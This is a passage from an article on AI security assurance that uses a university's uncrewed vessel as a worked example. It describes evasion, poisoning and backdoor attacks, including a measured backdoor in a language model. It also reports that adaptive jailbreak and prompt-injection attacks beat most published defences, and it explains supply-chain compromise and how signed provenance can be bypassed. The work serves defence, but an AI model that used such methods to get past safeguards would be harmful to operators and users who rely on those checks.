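# Combining AI, system, data and software security into one assurance process for AI systems

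## AI models, AI systems and the attacks on them

AI security is the part of computer security that deals with systems built on machine learning. In machine learning, a developer chooses a type of model, a set of examples and a training algorithm, rather than writing the rules that turn an input into an output. The algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs on the examples are good enough. This gives attackers openings that ordinary programs lack. An attacker who can change the examples can change the model's behaviour, and one who studies the finished model can often design inputs that make it fail. The model also runs on ordinary computers, loads ordinary software libraries and takes its inputs from sensors and networks, all of which people were attacking long before machine learning became common. Anyone deciding whether such a system is secure enough to use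 has to consider both groups of attacks, although different specialists study them and often use different terms.

### Basic terms

An AI model is the trained component alone, which turns an input into an output. An AI system is the model together with the data feeds, software, hardware, people and procedures through which it is used. Not every source separates the two. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as AI 100-2, uses "AI system", "AI technology" and "AI application" interchangeably. The distinction is still useful, because a model that classifies every test image correctly can be part of a system that passes false positions to its operator.

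Security specialists sort harm under three goals. Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020), in *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*, a paper from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, give an AI example for each:

- Confidentiality is the protection of data against unauthorised access. An attacker harms it by extracting patient records from a medical model.
- Integrity is the guarantee that data are complete, correct and free of tampering. An attacker harms it by making a model produce a specific wrong output.
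- Availability is the guarantee that people can use a service or its data as intended. An attacker harms it by making a spam filter block legitimate mail.

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a catalogue from Microsoft and Harvard, defines integrity as the assurance that only authorised parties can modify the system. Yet it also counts adding noise to an X-ray image, which changes a "normal" result to "abnormal", as an integrity attack. The attacker in that example submits an image as any user might and modifies nothing in the system. Vassilev and colleagues give a definition that fits such cases better, in which an integrity violation forces the system to perform against its intended objectives and produce the outputs the attacker wants. Under this wider definition, checking that nobody has altered the model file is only part of assuring integrity.

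A threat model describes the goals, access and knowledge of the attacker a defence must withstand. Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities for attacks on predictive models, including control of the training data, model parameters, source code and inputs at the time of use. They grade the attacker's knowledge from white-box (full knowledge of the model and its training data) through grey-box to black-box, where the attacker can at most send inputs and read the outputs. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defences and designs the attack around them, belongs near the white-box end.

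A security control is a technical or organisational measure that prevents, detects or limits an attack. Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a stated claim about a system is true. For example, a program that rejects altered model files is a control, and test records showing that it rejects them are evidence towards assurance. For machine learning, this evidence comes mostly from experiments. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the widely used algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that support some cryptography. Developers adopt many defences because they appear to work, so a new attack can overturn earlier evidence that a defence is effective.

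Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全*, a paper on the Chinese word that means both "safety" and "security", follows the assurance researchers Bloomfield and Rushby in defining safety as concerning the harm a system may do to its environment, and security as concerning the harm the environment may do to the system. Fog that hides a ship from a camera is a safety problem because no attacker is involved, whereas a pattern painted on the hull to hide the ship is a security problem. Either can cause a collision. Zhao gives the example of a self-driving car whose makers have addressed every hazard they identified. A security failure can still invalidate their claim that the car is safe, if an attacker gets past the signature check on software updates and changes a threshold in the perception software.

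### An uncrewed vessel

*Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2025) describes a system used with Bauza, an uncrewed surface vessel that the University of Plymouth usually operates from a remote centre on shore. The operator cannot see the vessel's surroundings directly, so software marks other ships on the screen. It uses data from a 4K camera, radar and AIS (the Automatic Identification System, the radio signal in which ships report their identity, position and size).

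For each frame, the software combines the camera picture and the radar and AIS displays into one image and passes it to three detection models, one for each source. Each model puts a box around every contact it detects, with a class such as "ship" and a confidence score. All three began as YOLOv8, an open-source object detector already trained on general images. The Plymouth team then trained them further on screen recordings that it collected at sea between 2022 and 2024 and labelled by hand. The AIS model works from a picture of the AIS display, not from the radio message, so an attacker could reach it through the radio or through the program that draws the display.

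Walter and colleagues built the system to test whether the sensors could check one another, and a later section describes that experiment. An attacker could target the vessel's sensors, models, downloaded code, training images and computers, its link to shore, or the person at a screen.

Four kinds of security cover this inventory. AI security protects the models' behaviour and the information stored in them during training against attacks that exploit how models learn. Data security protects the recordings and labels against alteration, loss and disclosure. Software security protects the code, from the detection library to the display program, against flaws and tampering. System security protects the whole system, including the sensors, the radio link, the user accounts and the operations centre's procedures.

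AI, system, data and software security overlap. A data team protects the training images in a file store with passwords and backups, but an intruder who relabels a few hundred of them has attacked the model. The model file is downloaded like any software package, yet a programmer who reviews it finds millions of numbers and no readable logic. Berghoff and colleagues trace such dependencies through a system's whole life and find that existing data sets, pre-trained networks and programming frameworks each bring their own risks. They propose existing methods for the classical weaknesses and new ones for those specific to AI. Most catalogues of attacks cover only one of these two groups. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the underlying platform to traditional cybersecurity, while Walter and colleagues include sensor spoofing but exclude model theft and privacy. A full list of attacks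 on the vessel has to draw on several catalogues.

### The attack classes on the vessel

Evasion means altering an input at the time of use so that the model gives a wrong output. In one standard form, the attacker starts from an image *x* that the model *f* classifies correctly, picks a wrong class *t*, and looks for the smallest change *δ* for which

*f*(*x* + *δ*) = *t*.

"Smallest" often means the smallest Euclidean length of *δ* over all the pixels, so that a human does not notice the change. An attacker with white-box access can calculate how each pixel affects the model's error and shift every pixel slightly in the most damaging direction, once or over many rounds. An attacker without that access can craft the image on a substitute model, because such images often work on other models too. The attacker can also send trial inputs to the target model and learn from its outputs. Vassilev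 and colleagues report that recent query-based methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

An attacker at sea usually has to alter the scene because they cannot edit pixels inside the camera. This is harder, since the altered pattern must keep working as distance, angle and light change. On land, researchers have used black and white stickers to make a classifier misread road signs. Several groups have designed patches that hide ships from camera-based detectors. An attacker could paint one on a boat near the Bauza, or mark a buoy so that the camera model outputs "ship". The public availability of YOLOv8 probably helps, because the attacker can test patterns on a model similar to the target.

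Real attackers may not use mathematical methods, and a threat model that includes only optimal attackers would miss those who don't. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. The researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made by simply cropping, masking or blurring images.

Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker alters the training data or the reference data. A modest share of bad data can have a large effect. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment on a model that sets doses of the blood thinner warfarin, in which 8% malicious samples changed the dose by about 75% for half of the patients. A backdoor is a form of poisoning that gives the model hidden behaviour, which appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. In an example from Walter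 and colleagues, the attacker plants a backdoor while a camera model is being trained and later attaches the trigger to a buoy, which the model then identifies as an oil tanker. The model performs normally without the trigger, so ordinary test images don't reveal the backdoor. The attacker needs access to the training data first and to the scene in front of the camera later. Control of the training code can replace access to the training data, which is a particular danger when an owner hires another company to do the training.

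Attackers can take information out of an AI system by stealing its model or recovering its training data. Siva Kumar and colleagues describe researchers who copied a credit-risk model on the BigML service with 1,150 queries in under ten minutes. Other researchers reconstructed faces from a recognition model so well that online workers could pick the person out of a line-up with 95% accuracy. Someone who captured the Bauza could copy its models directly, and an intruder in the operations centre who could feed images to the detectors might rebuild them by querying. Walter and colleagues judge these attacks less relevant to their application. That seems fair for a research boat in home waters but less so for a navy, whose training images may show where its vessels patrol. Theft can also help an attacker prepare other attacks, because a copy of the model gives them white-box instead of black-box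 access.

Spoofing means feeding a sensor or receiver a false signal that looks real. For example, an attacker with a suitable transmitter can broadcast the AIS message of a tanker that does not exist. The display then shows a tanker, and the AIS model correctly detects it. The model has made no error, so more robust training would not help. Spoofing has no entry of its own in NIST's index of attacks, and Walter and colleagues complain that many defences against adversarial AI do not address it. They also describe a stronger version, in which the attacker places a buoy at the false position so that the radar also picks up an echo there.

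Compromised software packages and model files reach the vessel through its developers. An attacker could replace the YOLOv8 file on a download site or slip malicious code into a library that the detectors need. Public stores have not always made such tampering difficult. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite an early check of models for the Caffe framework, which found one file whose digital fingerprint did not match the published one and 22 models with no fingerprint. (The section on provenance covers the usual remedies, signing and component inventories.) Attackers can also exploit bugs in legitimate software. In another case that Siva Kumar and colleagues describe, the attacker submits a corrupt image that triggers a bug in a library and causes a misclassification. The image enters through the same input as an evasion attack, but the fix is an ordinary software patch.

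Denial of service makes the system useless without necessarily deceiving anyone. Jamming the radio link would leave the operator with a frozen screen, and jamming the radar would blind one of the three models. Machine learning models are also open to energy-latency attacks, in which an input makes a model use far more computing power or time than usual, so a detection may come too late to act on. Researchers have built a patch that does this to vision transformers, a different family of models from the Bauza's detectors. Poisoning can also deny service by making a model too inaccurate to rely on.

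Prompt injection targets language models, which the vessel does not carry. For example, an assistant asked to summarise an e-mail follows a hidden instruction in it and sends the user's address book to a stranger. *AI Security Map* (Kato, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) treats a leak of personal information by this route as a breach of confidentiality. Vassilev and colleagues list prompt injection under integrity and availability as well.

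### One false ship, several routes

The table below compares these classes. It uses NIST's names but omits the identifier numbers, because NIST's web page for Vassilev and colleagues has carried a notice since June 2025 of an error on the index page, which lists many of those numbers. Organisations divide defence work differently, so the last column names the team whose usual duties are closest to the work required.

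| Attack class | Name in the NIST taxonomy | Entry point | Security goal harmed | Team that usually owns the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Evasion; black-box evasion | Scene in front of the camera or radar | Integrity | Machine learning |
| Poisoning and backdoors | Data, targeted and backdoor poisoning | Training images and labels; for backdoors, also the scene | Integrity, sometimes availability | Data management and machine learning |
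| Model theft | Model extraction | Copied files or repeated queries | Confidentiality | IT security and machine learning |
| Recovery of training data | Reconstruction; membership and property inference | Queries to the model or a stolen copy | Confidentiality | Data protection |
| Spoofing | No entry | AIS receiver, radar | Integrity | Navigation and sensor engineering |
| Compromised package or model file | Model poisoning, for model files; ordinary software attacks lie outside | Downloads and updates | Any of the three | Software development |
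| Denial of service | Energy-latency, for models; jamming has no entry | Radio link, sensors, model inputs | Availability | Networks and operations |
| Prompt injection | Prompt injection; indirect prompt injection | Text or other content that a language model reads | Any of the three | Application development |

Suppose the operator's screen shows a tanker ahead of the Bauza, where there is only open water and perhaps a buoy. A pattern on the buoy may have misled the camera model, or the buoy may carry the trigger for a backdoor that somebody planted in the training images two years ago. Someone may be broadcasting a false AIS message. A tampered library may be adding a detection that none of the three models produced. An intruder on the link to shore may be drawing the tanker on the operator's display while everything aboard works perfectly.

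Each team can check its own part and find nothing wrong. If the AIS message caused the false tanker, the machine-learning staff will find that the three models are accurate, and the software staff will find that the files are unaltered. If the backdoor caused it, the sensor engineers will find that the camera works properly, and the model will pass the usual accuracy test. The false tanker may look the same on the operator's screen in all five cases, and the operator still has to decide whether to change course.

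## Why protecting against one attack at a time is not enough

In March 2020 Berghoff and colleagues concluded that no single protective measure is sufficient for an AI application, and that developers must combine measures on several levels to reach even minimal security. These levels are laws, organisational rules, technical measures around the model and defences inside it. They treat the defences inside the model as a last resort that the other levels should reinforce. A working group of US defence and intelligence staff similarly complained in *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Shipp, Clouse and colleagues, 2020) that research concentrated on the model and offered no defence for the whole process from data collection to deployment.

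Both papers are old by the standards of this field, and researchers have since tested parts of the argument. It has five premises, and the evidence for some is much better than for others:

1. Attackers take the cheapest route to their goal.
2. Most defences designed for AI models cover one attack class.
3. Attackers who adapt to a defence have got past many published ones.
4. A defence against one attack can make another attack easier.
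5. Flaws in ordinary software can cause the same harm as attacks on the model.

If all five are true, an owner who strengthens one defence at a time may leave the overall risk roughly unchanged, or even raise it without noticing.

### Cheap routes and narrow defences

Berghoff and colleagues judge whether an attack is realistic mainly by how much effort it takes. An attack takes more effort if the attacker has to alter many training samples, work by hand, be physically present or cope with real-world conditions. An attacker who wants to hide a boat from the Bauza with a painted pattern has to test the pattern in different light and then bring the boat close. Broadcasting a false AIS message takes only a suitable transmitter within range. If the Plymouth team made its camera model resist painted patterns, a sensible attacker would use the transmitter. If the team then protected against false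 AIS messages, the attacker might go back to painting. Berghoff and colleagues expect attackers to compare their options again whenever a defender blocks one of them.

This premise rests mostly on reasoning about incentives. Smith and Ingram (2025) give it some support in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, a survey from Sandia National Laboratories in the US. They find that ordinary cyber attacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematical ones, provided the attacker can already reach the computers. The phishing pages whose makers cropped or blurred images are also consistent with the premise. However, this is evidence that attackers use simple methods, which is weaker than evidence that they switch methods when a defender blocks one. Some attackers will also choose a harder or more expensive route if it leaves fewer traces.

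There is better evidence that defences are narrow. *Amulet* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) examined 11 software libraries that developers use to test models for security, privacy or fairness problems. No library covered all three, and none could measure how a defence against one risk affects an unrelated one. Earlier, Shipp and colleagues found that many studies focused mainly on evasion, and that defences which worked on images and spam had limited success in protecting computer networks. Five years later, Smith and Ingram still described most frameworks for red-teaming (simulating attacks to find weaknesses) as centred on the model.

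This is good evidence about published research, but weaker evidence about what companies deploy. There are also exceptions. Removing unusual records from the training data defends against poisoning, and a similar check at the time of use can catch some evasion attempts, because altered inputs are often unusual too.

### What adaptive attackers have shown

In 2020, Berghoff and colleagues knew of no general defence that reliably withstood attackers who understood how it worked. They considered adversarial training the best available option, but it helped only against particular kinds of attack. In adversarial training, the developer adds inputs altered by an attack to the training examples.

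*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences for language models against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users try to get round a model's own restrictions. The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against two defences that make the user's instructions more prominent, a fixed set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. In a competition run for the study, over 500 human participants beat every defence they faced.

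These figures don't measure how likely a real attack is to succeed. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a large amount of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much work that would take. They also tested each defence alone. The Bauza carries no language model, and an attacker at sea gets far fewer attempts than one who can query a model all day. Still, Nasr and colleagues point out that researchers have regularly broken image, backdoor and poisoning defences too, often with variants of simple, known attacks.

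Work from 2026 mostly agrees that protecting against one attack at a time is not enough. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a test of eight defences against indirect prompt injection, in which adaptive attacks beat each defence more than half of the time. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that adaptive testing of defences for web-browsing AI agents is still limited in scope. There is therefore no strong evidence on whether many of those defences work.

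One type of defence did hold. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes automated attack campaigns of 500 rounds. The strongest defences that relied on the model itself lasted between 247 and 277 rounds and then collapsed, so a test of 200 rounds would have passed them. A filter on the model's output leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This is a single study of one kind of harm, with an attacker who could not see inside the system. It does suggest that the premise applies best to defences that depend on the model's own behaviour, and less to simple checks placed after it. (A later section covers how to design tests with adaptive attackers.)

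### Defences that weaken one another

Ordinary training adjusts a model's internal numbers *θ* to make its average error on the training examples small. Adversarial training makes the average *worst* error small, where the worst error is the largest one an attacker can cause by changing an input *x* by at most *r*:

min over *θ* of the average of max over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *r* of *ℓ*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*).

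Here *y* is the correct label and *ℓ* measures the error. The resulting model is harder to fool with small changes, but it also memorises some of the altered examples, so its outputs on records it trained on differ more from its outputs on new records. Membership inference attacks use this difference to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. A navy that hardened its camera model this way could make it easier for an attacker to confirm that a given recording, made in a given place, was in the training set.

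*SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023), a survey of how seven defences affect eight risks, lists many cases where defending against one risk increases another. Adversarial training makes it easier to reconstruct training data and steal the model. Differential privacy, which limits how much the model can learn from any one record, can make evasion easier, depending on the training settings. Removing outliers from the training data exposes other records, because the retrained model memorises those instead. Some defences rely on a weakness that others try to remove. For example, most watermarking schemes prove ownership of a model by planting what is effectively a backdoor, so they work only if the model is open to poisoning. Duddu and colleagues also list 14 pairs of defence and risk that nobody had studied, and tested two of them.

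The survey mostly gives the direction of each effect, not its size, but Waheed and colleagues measured a few pairs. They trained models adversarially, stole them by querying, and counted how often the copy gave the same answer as the original. As they made the adversarial training stronger, this agreement rose from 88% to nearly 100% on a set of face photographs, but only from 95% to 98% on census records. The original face model also became less accurate, and the share of matching answers that were correct fell from 84% to 66%. The researchers found no clear effect of adversarial training on attribute inference, in which an attacker guesses a hidden personal characteristic. On the census data, the attacker's accuracy in guessing race went from about 59% to 61%, which they treat as normal variation.

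Side effects can also be helpful. A training procedure *M* is differentially private if, for any two training sets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record and any set of outcomes *O*,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *O*] ≤ *e*^*ε* · Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *O*] + *δ*.

In this formula, *δ* is a small probability that the limit fails, and a smaller *ε* means stronger privacy. Waheed and colleagues planted a backdoor in a three-billion-parameter language model, using a training set of 67,349 records, and measured how often the trigger worked with and without private training.

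| Poisoned records | No defence | Private training, *ε* = 8 | Private training, *ε* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

Differential privacy almost eliminated the backdoor at 67 poisoned records but had no useful effect at 3,367. It limits the influence of single records, so its protection weakens when many records push the model in the same direction. For *k* records, the factor in the formula grows to about *e*^(*kε*). With 67 records and *ε* = 1, that factor is already too large to guarantee anything, so the 2.0% is only an experimental result. The stronger privacy setting also reduced accuracy by up to 7.6 percentage points. By comparison, a filter designed to remove triggers from text kept the backdoor's success rate between about 7% and 8% at every level of poisoning.

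There is strong evidence that defences interact, but only weak evidence of how much. The measured effects vary with the data, the model and the strength of the attack, so the Plymouth team would have to measure for itself what adversarial training does to the Bauza's detectors. One useful measurement would be how easily an attacker could copy the hardened model.

### The same harm through ordinary software

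An attacker who can change the software around a model may not need to attack the model. Smith and Ingram describe how a compromised library could add noise to images before they reach a model, or alter the step that scales its inputs. The model would then make errors similar to those from an evasion attack. Adversarial training might not help, because the attacker could make the changes as large as needed. On the Bauza, the obvious target is the program that builds the combined image for all three detectors.

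Attackers already use such routes to get into AI projects. In late 2022 someone uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to the main public index of Python software. It had the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, and the standard installer downloaded the malicious version instead of the real one. In early 2024 researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, that could run an attacker's code when a user loaded them. Similar files were still appearing a year later.

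These incidents show that the entry points are real, but they are weaker evidence for the rest of the premise. The torchtriton package collected usernames and files but did not change the models' outputs. Smith and Ingram's example of noise in images is a possible attack rather than a reported one. Still, it is fairly safe to infer that an intruder who can run code on the machine can also change what the model receives or returns.

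Conventional security work doesn't remove the need for AI-specific defences either. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the views of more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, argues that older cybersecurity practices alone cannot fully deal with the threats to advanced AI systems. Some of its authors work for companies that sell AI security services, as the paper discloses, so its call for more security work deserves some caution. But the attack classes support this particular claim, since a software patch cannot remove a backdoor that the model learned from its training data.

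### The arithmetic of layers

The five premises show why one defence is too few, but they don't show that several are enough. That depends on whether the defences fail on the same attacks. Suppose a system has three layers of defence, each of which misses 10% of attacks, and an attack succeeds only if all three miss it. If the layers fail independently, the joint miss rate is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

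Now suppose that 5% of attacks pass all three layers for a shared reason, while each layer still misses 10% overall. Let *q* be the share of the remaining attacks that each layer misses. Then

0.05 + 0.95*q* = 0.10, so *q* ≈ 0.053.

If the layers fail independently on those remaining attacks, the joint miss rate is

0.05 + 0.95*q*³ ≈ 0.0501, or about 5%.

This is 50 times the earlier figure, although testing each layer on its own would give 10% in both cases. The table extends the example to a fourth layer.

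| Arrangement | Joint miss rate | Successful attacks out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 10% | 1,000 |
| Three independent layers | 0.1% | 10 |
| Three layers with a shared 5% weakness | 5.01% | 501 |
| Four layers with the same shared weakness | 5.00% | 500 |
| Three layers with the shared weakness, plus one independent layer | 0.50% | 50 |

A fourth layer adds almost no protection if it shares the other layers' weakness, but cuts successful attacks to a tenth if it fails for unrelated reasons. *Beyond Pattern Matching* similarly argues that attackers using prompt injection find it harder to evade several unrelated detection signals at once than a stronger version of one signal.

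Engineers call an event that defeats several supposedly separate protections a common-cause failure. The Bauza has some plausible candidates. Its three detectors all began as the same YOLOv8 model, so a backdoor in that file might survive in all of them. Misleading images often work on more than one model, which is why Berghoff and colleagues advise anyone who runs several models side by side to choose different designs and train them on separate data. They describe the expected benefit as their intuition, not as a measured result. (A later section covers the vessel experiment, which looked at whether different sensors could catch one another's errors.)

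The calculation also understates the risk in two ways. First, it treats attacks as random draws from a fixed collection, but an attacker can keep trying. At a joint miss rate of 5%, 14 random attempts give a better than even chance of at least one success, compared with 693 attempts at 0.1%. An attacker who learns from failures needs fewer attempts, although each failure also gives the operator a chance to notice. Second, it assumes that each layer misses 10% of attacks, a figure that has to come from a realistic test. If adaptive attacks raised each layer's miss rate to 95%, as happened with some of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, three independent layers would still miss about 86% of attacks. A real combination might do better, because a single input would have to beat all three layers at once, but combining weak defences does not replace the need for a good one.

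### Objections to a joined process

The most practical objection to broad testing is that a team with a fixed budget that examines the sensors, software, data and models will spend less time on each, and may miss a flaw that a specialist would have found. Waheed and colleagues openly chose wide coverage over depth in any one risk when they built their testing library. The backdoor results show the danger of shallow tests, since a team that tried only 67 poisoned records would have thought differential privacy was an excellent defence.

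A joined process need not examine every route of attack in equal depth. It can start with a quick survey of all the routes, then assign specialists to those that are easy for an attacker to use and harmful to the owner. A month of work on the Bauza's camera model achieves little if anyone with a transmitter can still make a false tanker appear on the screen. This approach still loses some depth, and for a simple system with one realistic route of attack, a single specialist review may be a better use of the money.

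Each added component, including a security tool, also gives attackers something new to attack. Berghoff and colleagues warn that the frameworks developers use to build models can contain bugs or backdoors. Methods that explain a model's decisions can help a developer find faults, but Duddu and colleagues report that the explanations also help attackers fool the model, steal it and identify its training data.

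This objection is valid, but it only means that a new control has to remove more risk than it adds. Suppose 5% of attacks currently succeed and a new filter would halve that to 2.5%. The filter is worth having if its own flaws let in another 1% of attacks, for a total of 3.5%, but not if they let in another 3%, for a total of 5.5%. People rarely know these figures precisely, which is a reason to prefer small, simple controls that they can inspect. A joined process helps because the same people consider both the benefit and the new exposure. When teams work separately, the machine-learning team may add an explanation tool that the software team never reviews.

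The last objection is that if everyone is responsible for the security of the whole vessel, each team may assume that another has dealt with the problem. But dividing responsibility among teams also leaves gaps, as in the false tanker case. Smith and Ingram describe a gap between the AI and cybersecurity communities that newer assessment methods are only beginning to close.

A joined process can keep individual responsibility for each control and add one named person who answers for the whole system. On the Bauza, the sensor engineers would still be responsible for the AIS receiver and the machine-learning staff for the detectors. The additional person would have to find out why there is a tanker on the screen, with the authority to take the vessel out of service until someone can explain it. Whether this works better than separate teams depends on how organisations behave, and so far it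 has been argued but not measured.

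## Tracing where data, models and code come from

Provenance is a record of where data, code or a model came from and what people or programs did to it. If the Bauza's screen shows a tanker that isn't there, whoever investigates needs to know which model files the vessel was running, which recordings were used to train them, and who could have changed the files or the recordings. Provenance records also let anyone who receives a file check whether it has been altered and, if so, reject it. After an incident, investigators can use the records to work out which models a bad file affected. Both uses fail if an attacker can rewrite the records, so most provenance methods rely on cryptography.

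### Hashes, signatures and inventories

A cryptographic hash function *H* turns a file of any size into a short string called a digest, which is 256 bits long for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same digest, and changing a single label gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 digest. A receiver who knows the correct digest can therefore detect any change by computing the digest of the file they received and comparing the two. But the receiver has to get the correct digest from somewhere the attacker doesn't control. If the Plymouth team took a model and its digest from the same compromised website, the attacker could have replaced both.

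Digital signatures reduce this problem. A publisher has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key. It signs a file *m* by computing

*s* = Sign(private key, *H*(*m*)).

Anyone can then run Verify(public key, *H*(*m*), *s*), which succeeds only if the signer held the private key and *m* has not changed. The receiver needs one trusted public key instead of a trusted digest for every file. *Sentry* (2025) describes how Sigstore, a framework for signing software, hashes and signs a file, then bundles the signature with the certificate or public key needed to check it. A public log of signatures makes it harder for a thief to use a stolen key unnoticed.

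An attestation is a signed statement about how a file was made. With in-toto, a framework for software builds, each build step produces a signed record, so a receiver can check that the output of one step became the input of the next. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) adds graded levels of assurance on top of in-toto (Cesarano and Monperrus, *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, 2026). The Open Source Security Foundation has a signing format for models. A publisher using it hashes the files in a model's directory and signs the digests (*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, 2026).

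A bill of materials is an inventory of the parts in a product, an idea that *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) traces to manufacturing. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a program's libraries and other components in a machine-readable format. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) adds models, data sets and training details. SPDX and CycloneDX are two widely used formats. When somebody reports a flaw in a library, an owner with inventories can search them for every affected system instead of asking each team, although an inventory doesn't stop an attack by itself.

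A valid signature shows whose private key signed a file and that the file has not changed since. It does not show that the contents are harmless, or even that the signer looked at them, which is the main limit of all these methods.

### One model, from the camera to the vessel

In May 2025 six government security agencies from the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK published joint guidance on securing the data behind AI systems. The Coalition for Secure AI's industry paper, *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), followed a month later and covers training in more detail. Together they give enough detail to work out what tracing provenance would involve for the Bauza's camera model. The example that follows is illustrative and does not describe the Plymouth team's practice.

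After each voyage, a crew member hashes the recordings and signs the list of hashes, along with the date, place and camera. NSA, CISA, FBI, ASD's ACSC, NCSC-NZ and NCSC-UK (2025) advise signing the original version of any data set and having anyone who later changes it sign the new version. They also recommend a database that accepts new entries but never alters old ones, so that no single person can rewrite its history unnoticed. The crew should sign early, because a signature made a month later can't show whether the files changed during that month.

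The people who draw boxes around ships then sign their labels. If an intruder relabels a few hundred images in the file store, the team can detect the change because the new labels carry no valid signature. When an image is permanently cropped or flipped, the team stores the result as a new entry with a note of the change. It also helps to record who labelled each image and which version of the instructions they used, since the properties of labelled data depend on both, as Cesarano and Monperrus point out.

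Before training starts, the training program checks the database's certificate. If the check fails, the six agencies advise aborting the run and auditing the whole database. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a manifest of every data source, with its version, digest and preprocessing steps, and a tamper-proof record of the proportions in which developers mix the sources. An attacker who changed a mix from 5% forum posts to 50% could change a language model's behaviour without altering any documents. The coalition also recommends that developers fix every software library to a version with a known digest. It recommends that they sign each checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) and verify it before the next stage. For the Bauza, the first checkpoint to verify is the downloaded YOLOv8 file.

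The training service then signs an attestation that names the data, code, settings and finished model. This record matters more than a build log does in ordinary software, because programmers can regenerate a lost log by repeating the build, but nobody can reconstruct the history of a training run afterwards.

A release manager packages the detectors with their configuration files and the display program, and signs the whole release. The vessel's computer holds the manager's public key and verifies the signature before opening any of the files, because some model files can run an attacker's code when a program loads them. It should also check the version number, because otherwise an attacker could supply an old release with a valid signature and a known flaw.

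| Step | What the team records and hashes | Who signs | What the receiver checks | Attack this stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Recordings, date, place, camera | Crew member | Data team compares digests on import | Altered recordings (poisoning) |
| Labelling | Labels, instructions, labeller | Labeller | Training program rejects unsigned labels | Relabelling by an intruder (poisoning) |
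| Training | Data list, code, libraries, settings, starting model | Training service | Release manager compares the attestation with the approved inputs | Swapped data, code or starting model |
| Packaging | Every file in the release, SBOM and AIBOM | Release manager | Shore team looks for unlisted or vulnerable parts | Compromised packages |
| Distribution | Digests and version number | Release manager | Vessel checks signature and version | Replaced or outdated downloads |
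| Loading | Digest of each file in use | Vessel's computer, in its log | Vessel rechecks files before opening them | Files altered on board |

These checks don't protect against evasion, spoofing or jamming, because those attacks don't change the files. Signatures don't prevent model theft either, since a thief can copy a signed file as easily as an unsigned one. An intruder with full control of the vessel's computer can also switch off the last check in the table.

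The joint guidance is most useful for separating the duties of data publishers from those of data users. It covers every stage from planning to operation and lists ten general practices, from encryption to secure deletion. It gives no evidence of how much poisoning each practice prevents or what it costs, so a small team has little help in deciding where to start. It also suggests asking suppliers to certify that their systems are free from known compromised data, which would not cover poisoning that nobody has discovered yet.

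### Data poisoned before anyone signs it

Suppose one of the labellers takes a bribe and labels every buoy that has a certain pattern as a ship. The labeller signs the labels, the training program accepts them, and the release manager signs a model that contains a backdoor. Every check in the table passes. An investigator could later use the records to list every label from that person and every model trained on them.

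An attacker can also take over the build pipeline that produces the signatures. Early in 2026, attackers used a compromised dependency in the build pipeline of LiteLLM, a library for working with language models, to publish a backdoored release that stole cloud credentials. Cesarano and Monperrus use the case to show that a compromised pipeline can add malicious code and still issue valid signatures, because the file does come from the legitimate build system.

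For ordinary software, an independent party can check that a program came from the stated source code by compiling that code in the same environment and comparing digests. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) reports that Debian, a version of Linux, can now reproduce over 96% of its packages for one common type of processor in continuous tests. This check doesn't work for training. The order in which graphics processors carry out operations affects rounding, and the differences build up over millions of small adjustments. Two honest runs of the same procedure therefore give different models, so a mismatch doesn't prove that either run was dishonest. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that SLSA and in-toto leave this gap open and shift trust from the model to whoever signs the attestation.

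They suggest narrowing the gap by having a second party repeat the data preparation and file format conversion, which usually give identical results each time, and compare digests. Only the training step then has to rely on attestation. Processors that sign a record of what they ran could strengthen that step, but this does not yet exist at the scale of the largest training runs. The Plymouth team could do the simpler part now by having a second computer rebuild the training images from the signed recordings.

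### Web data that changes after listing

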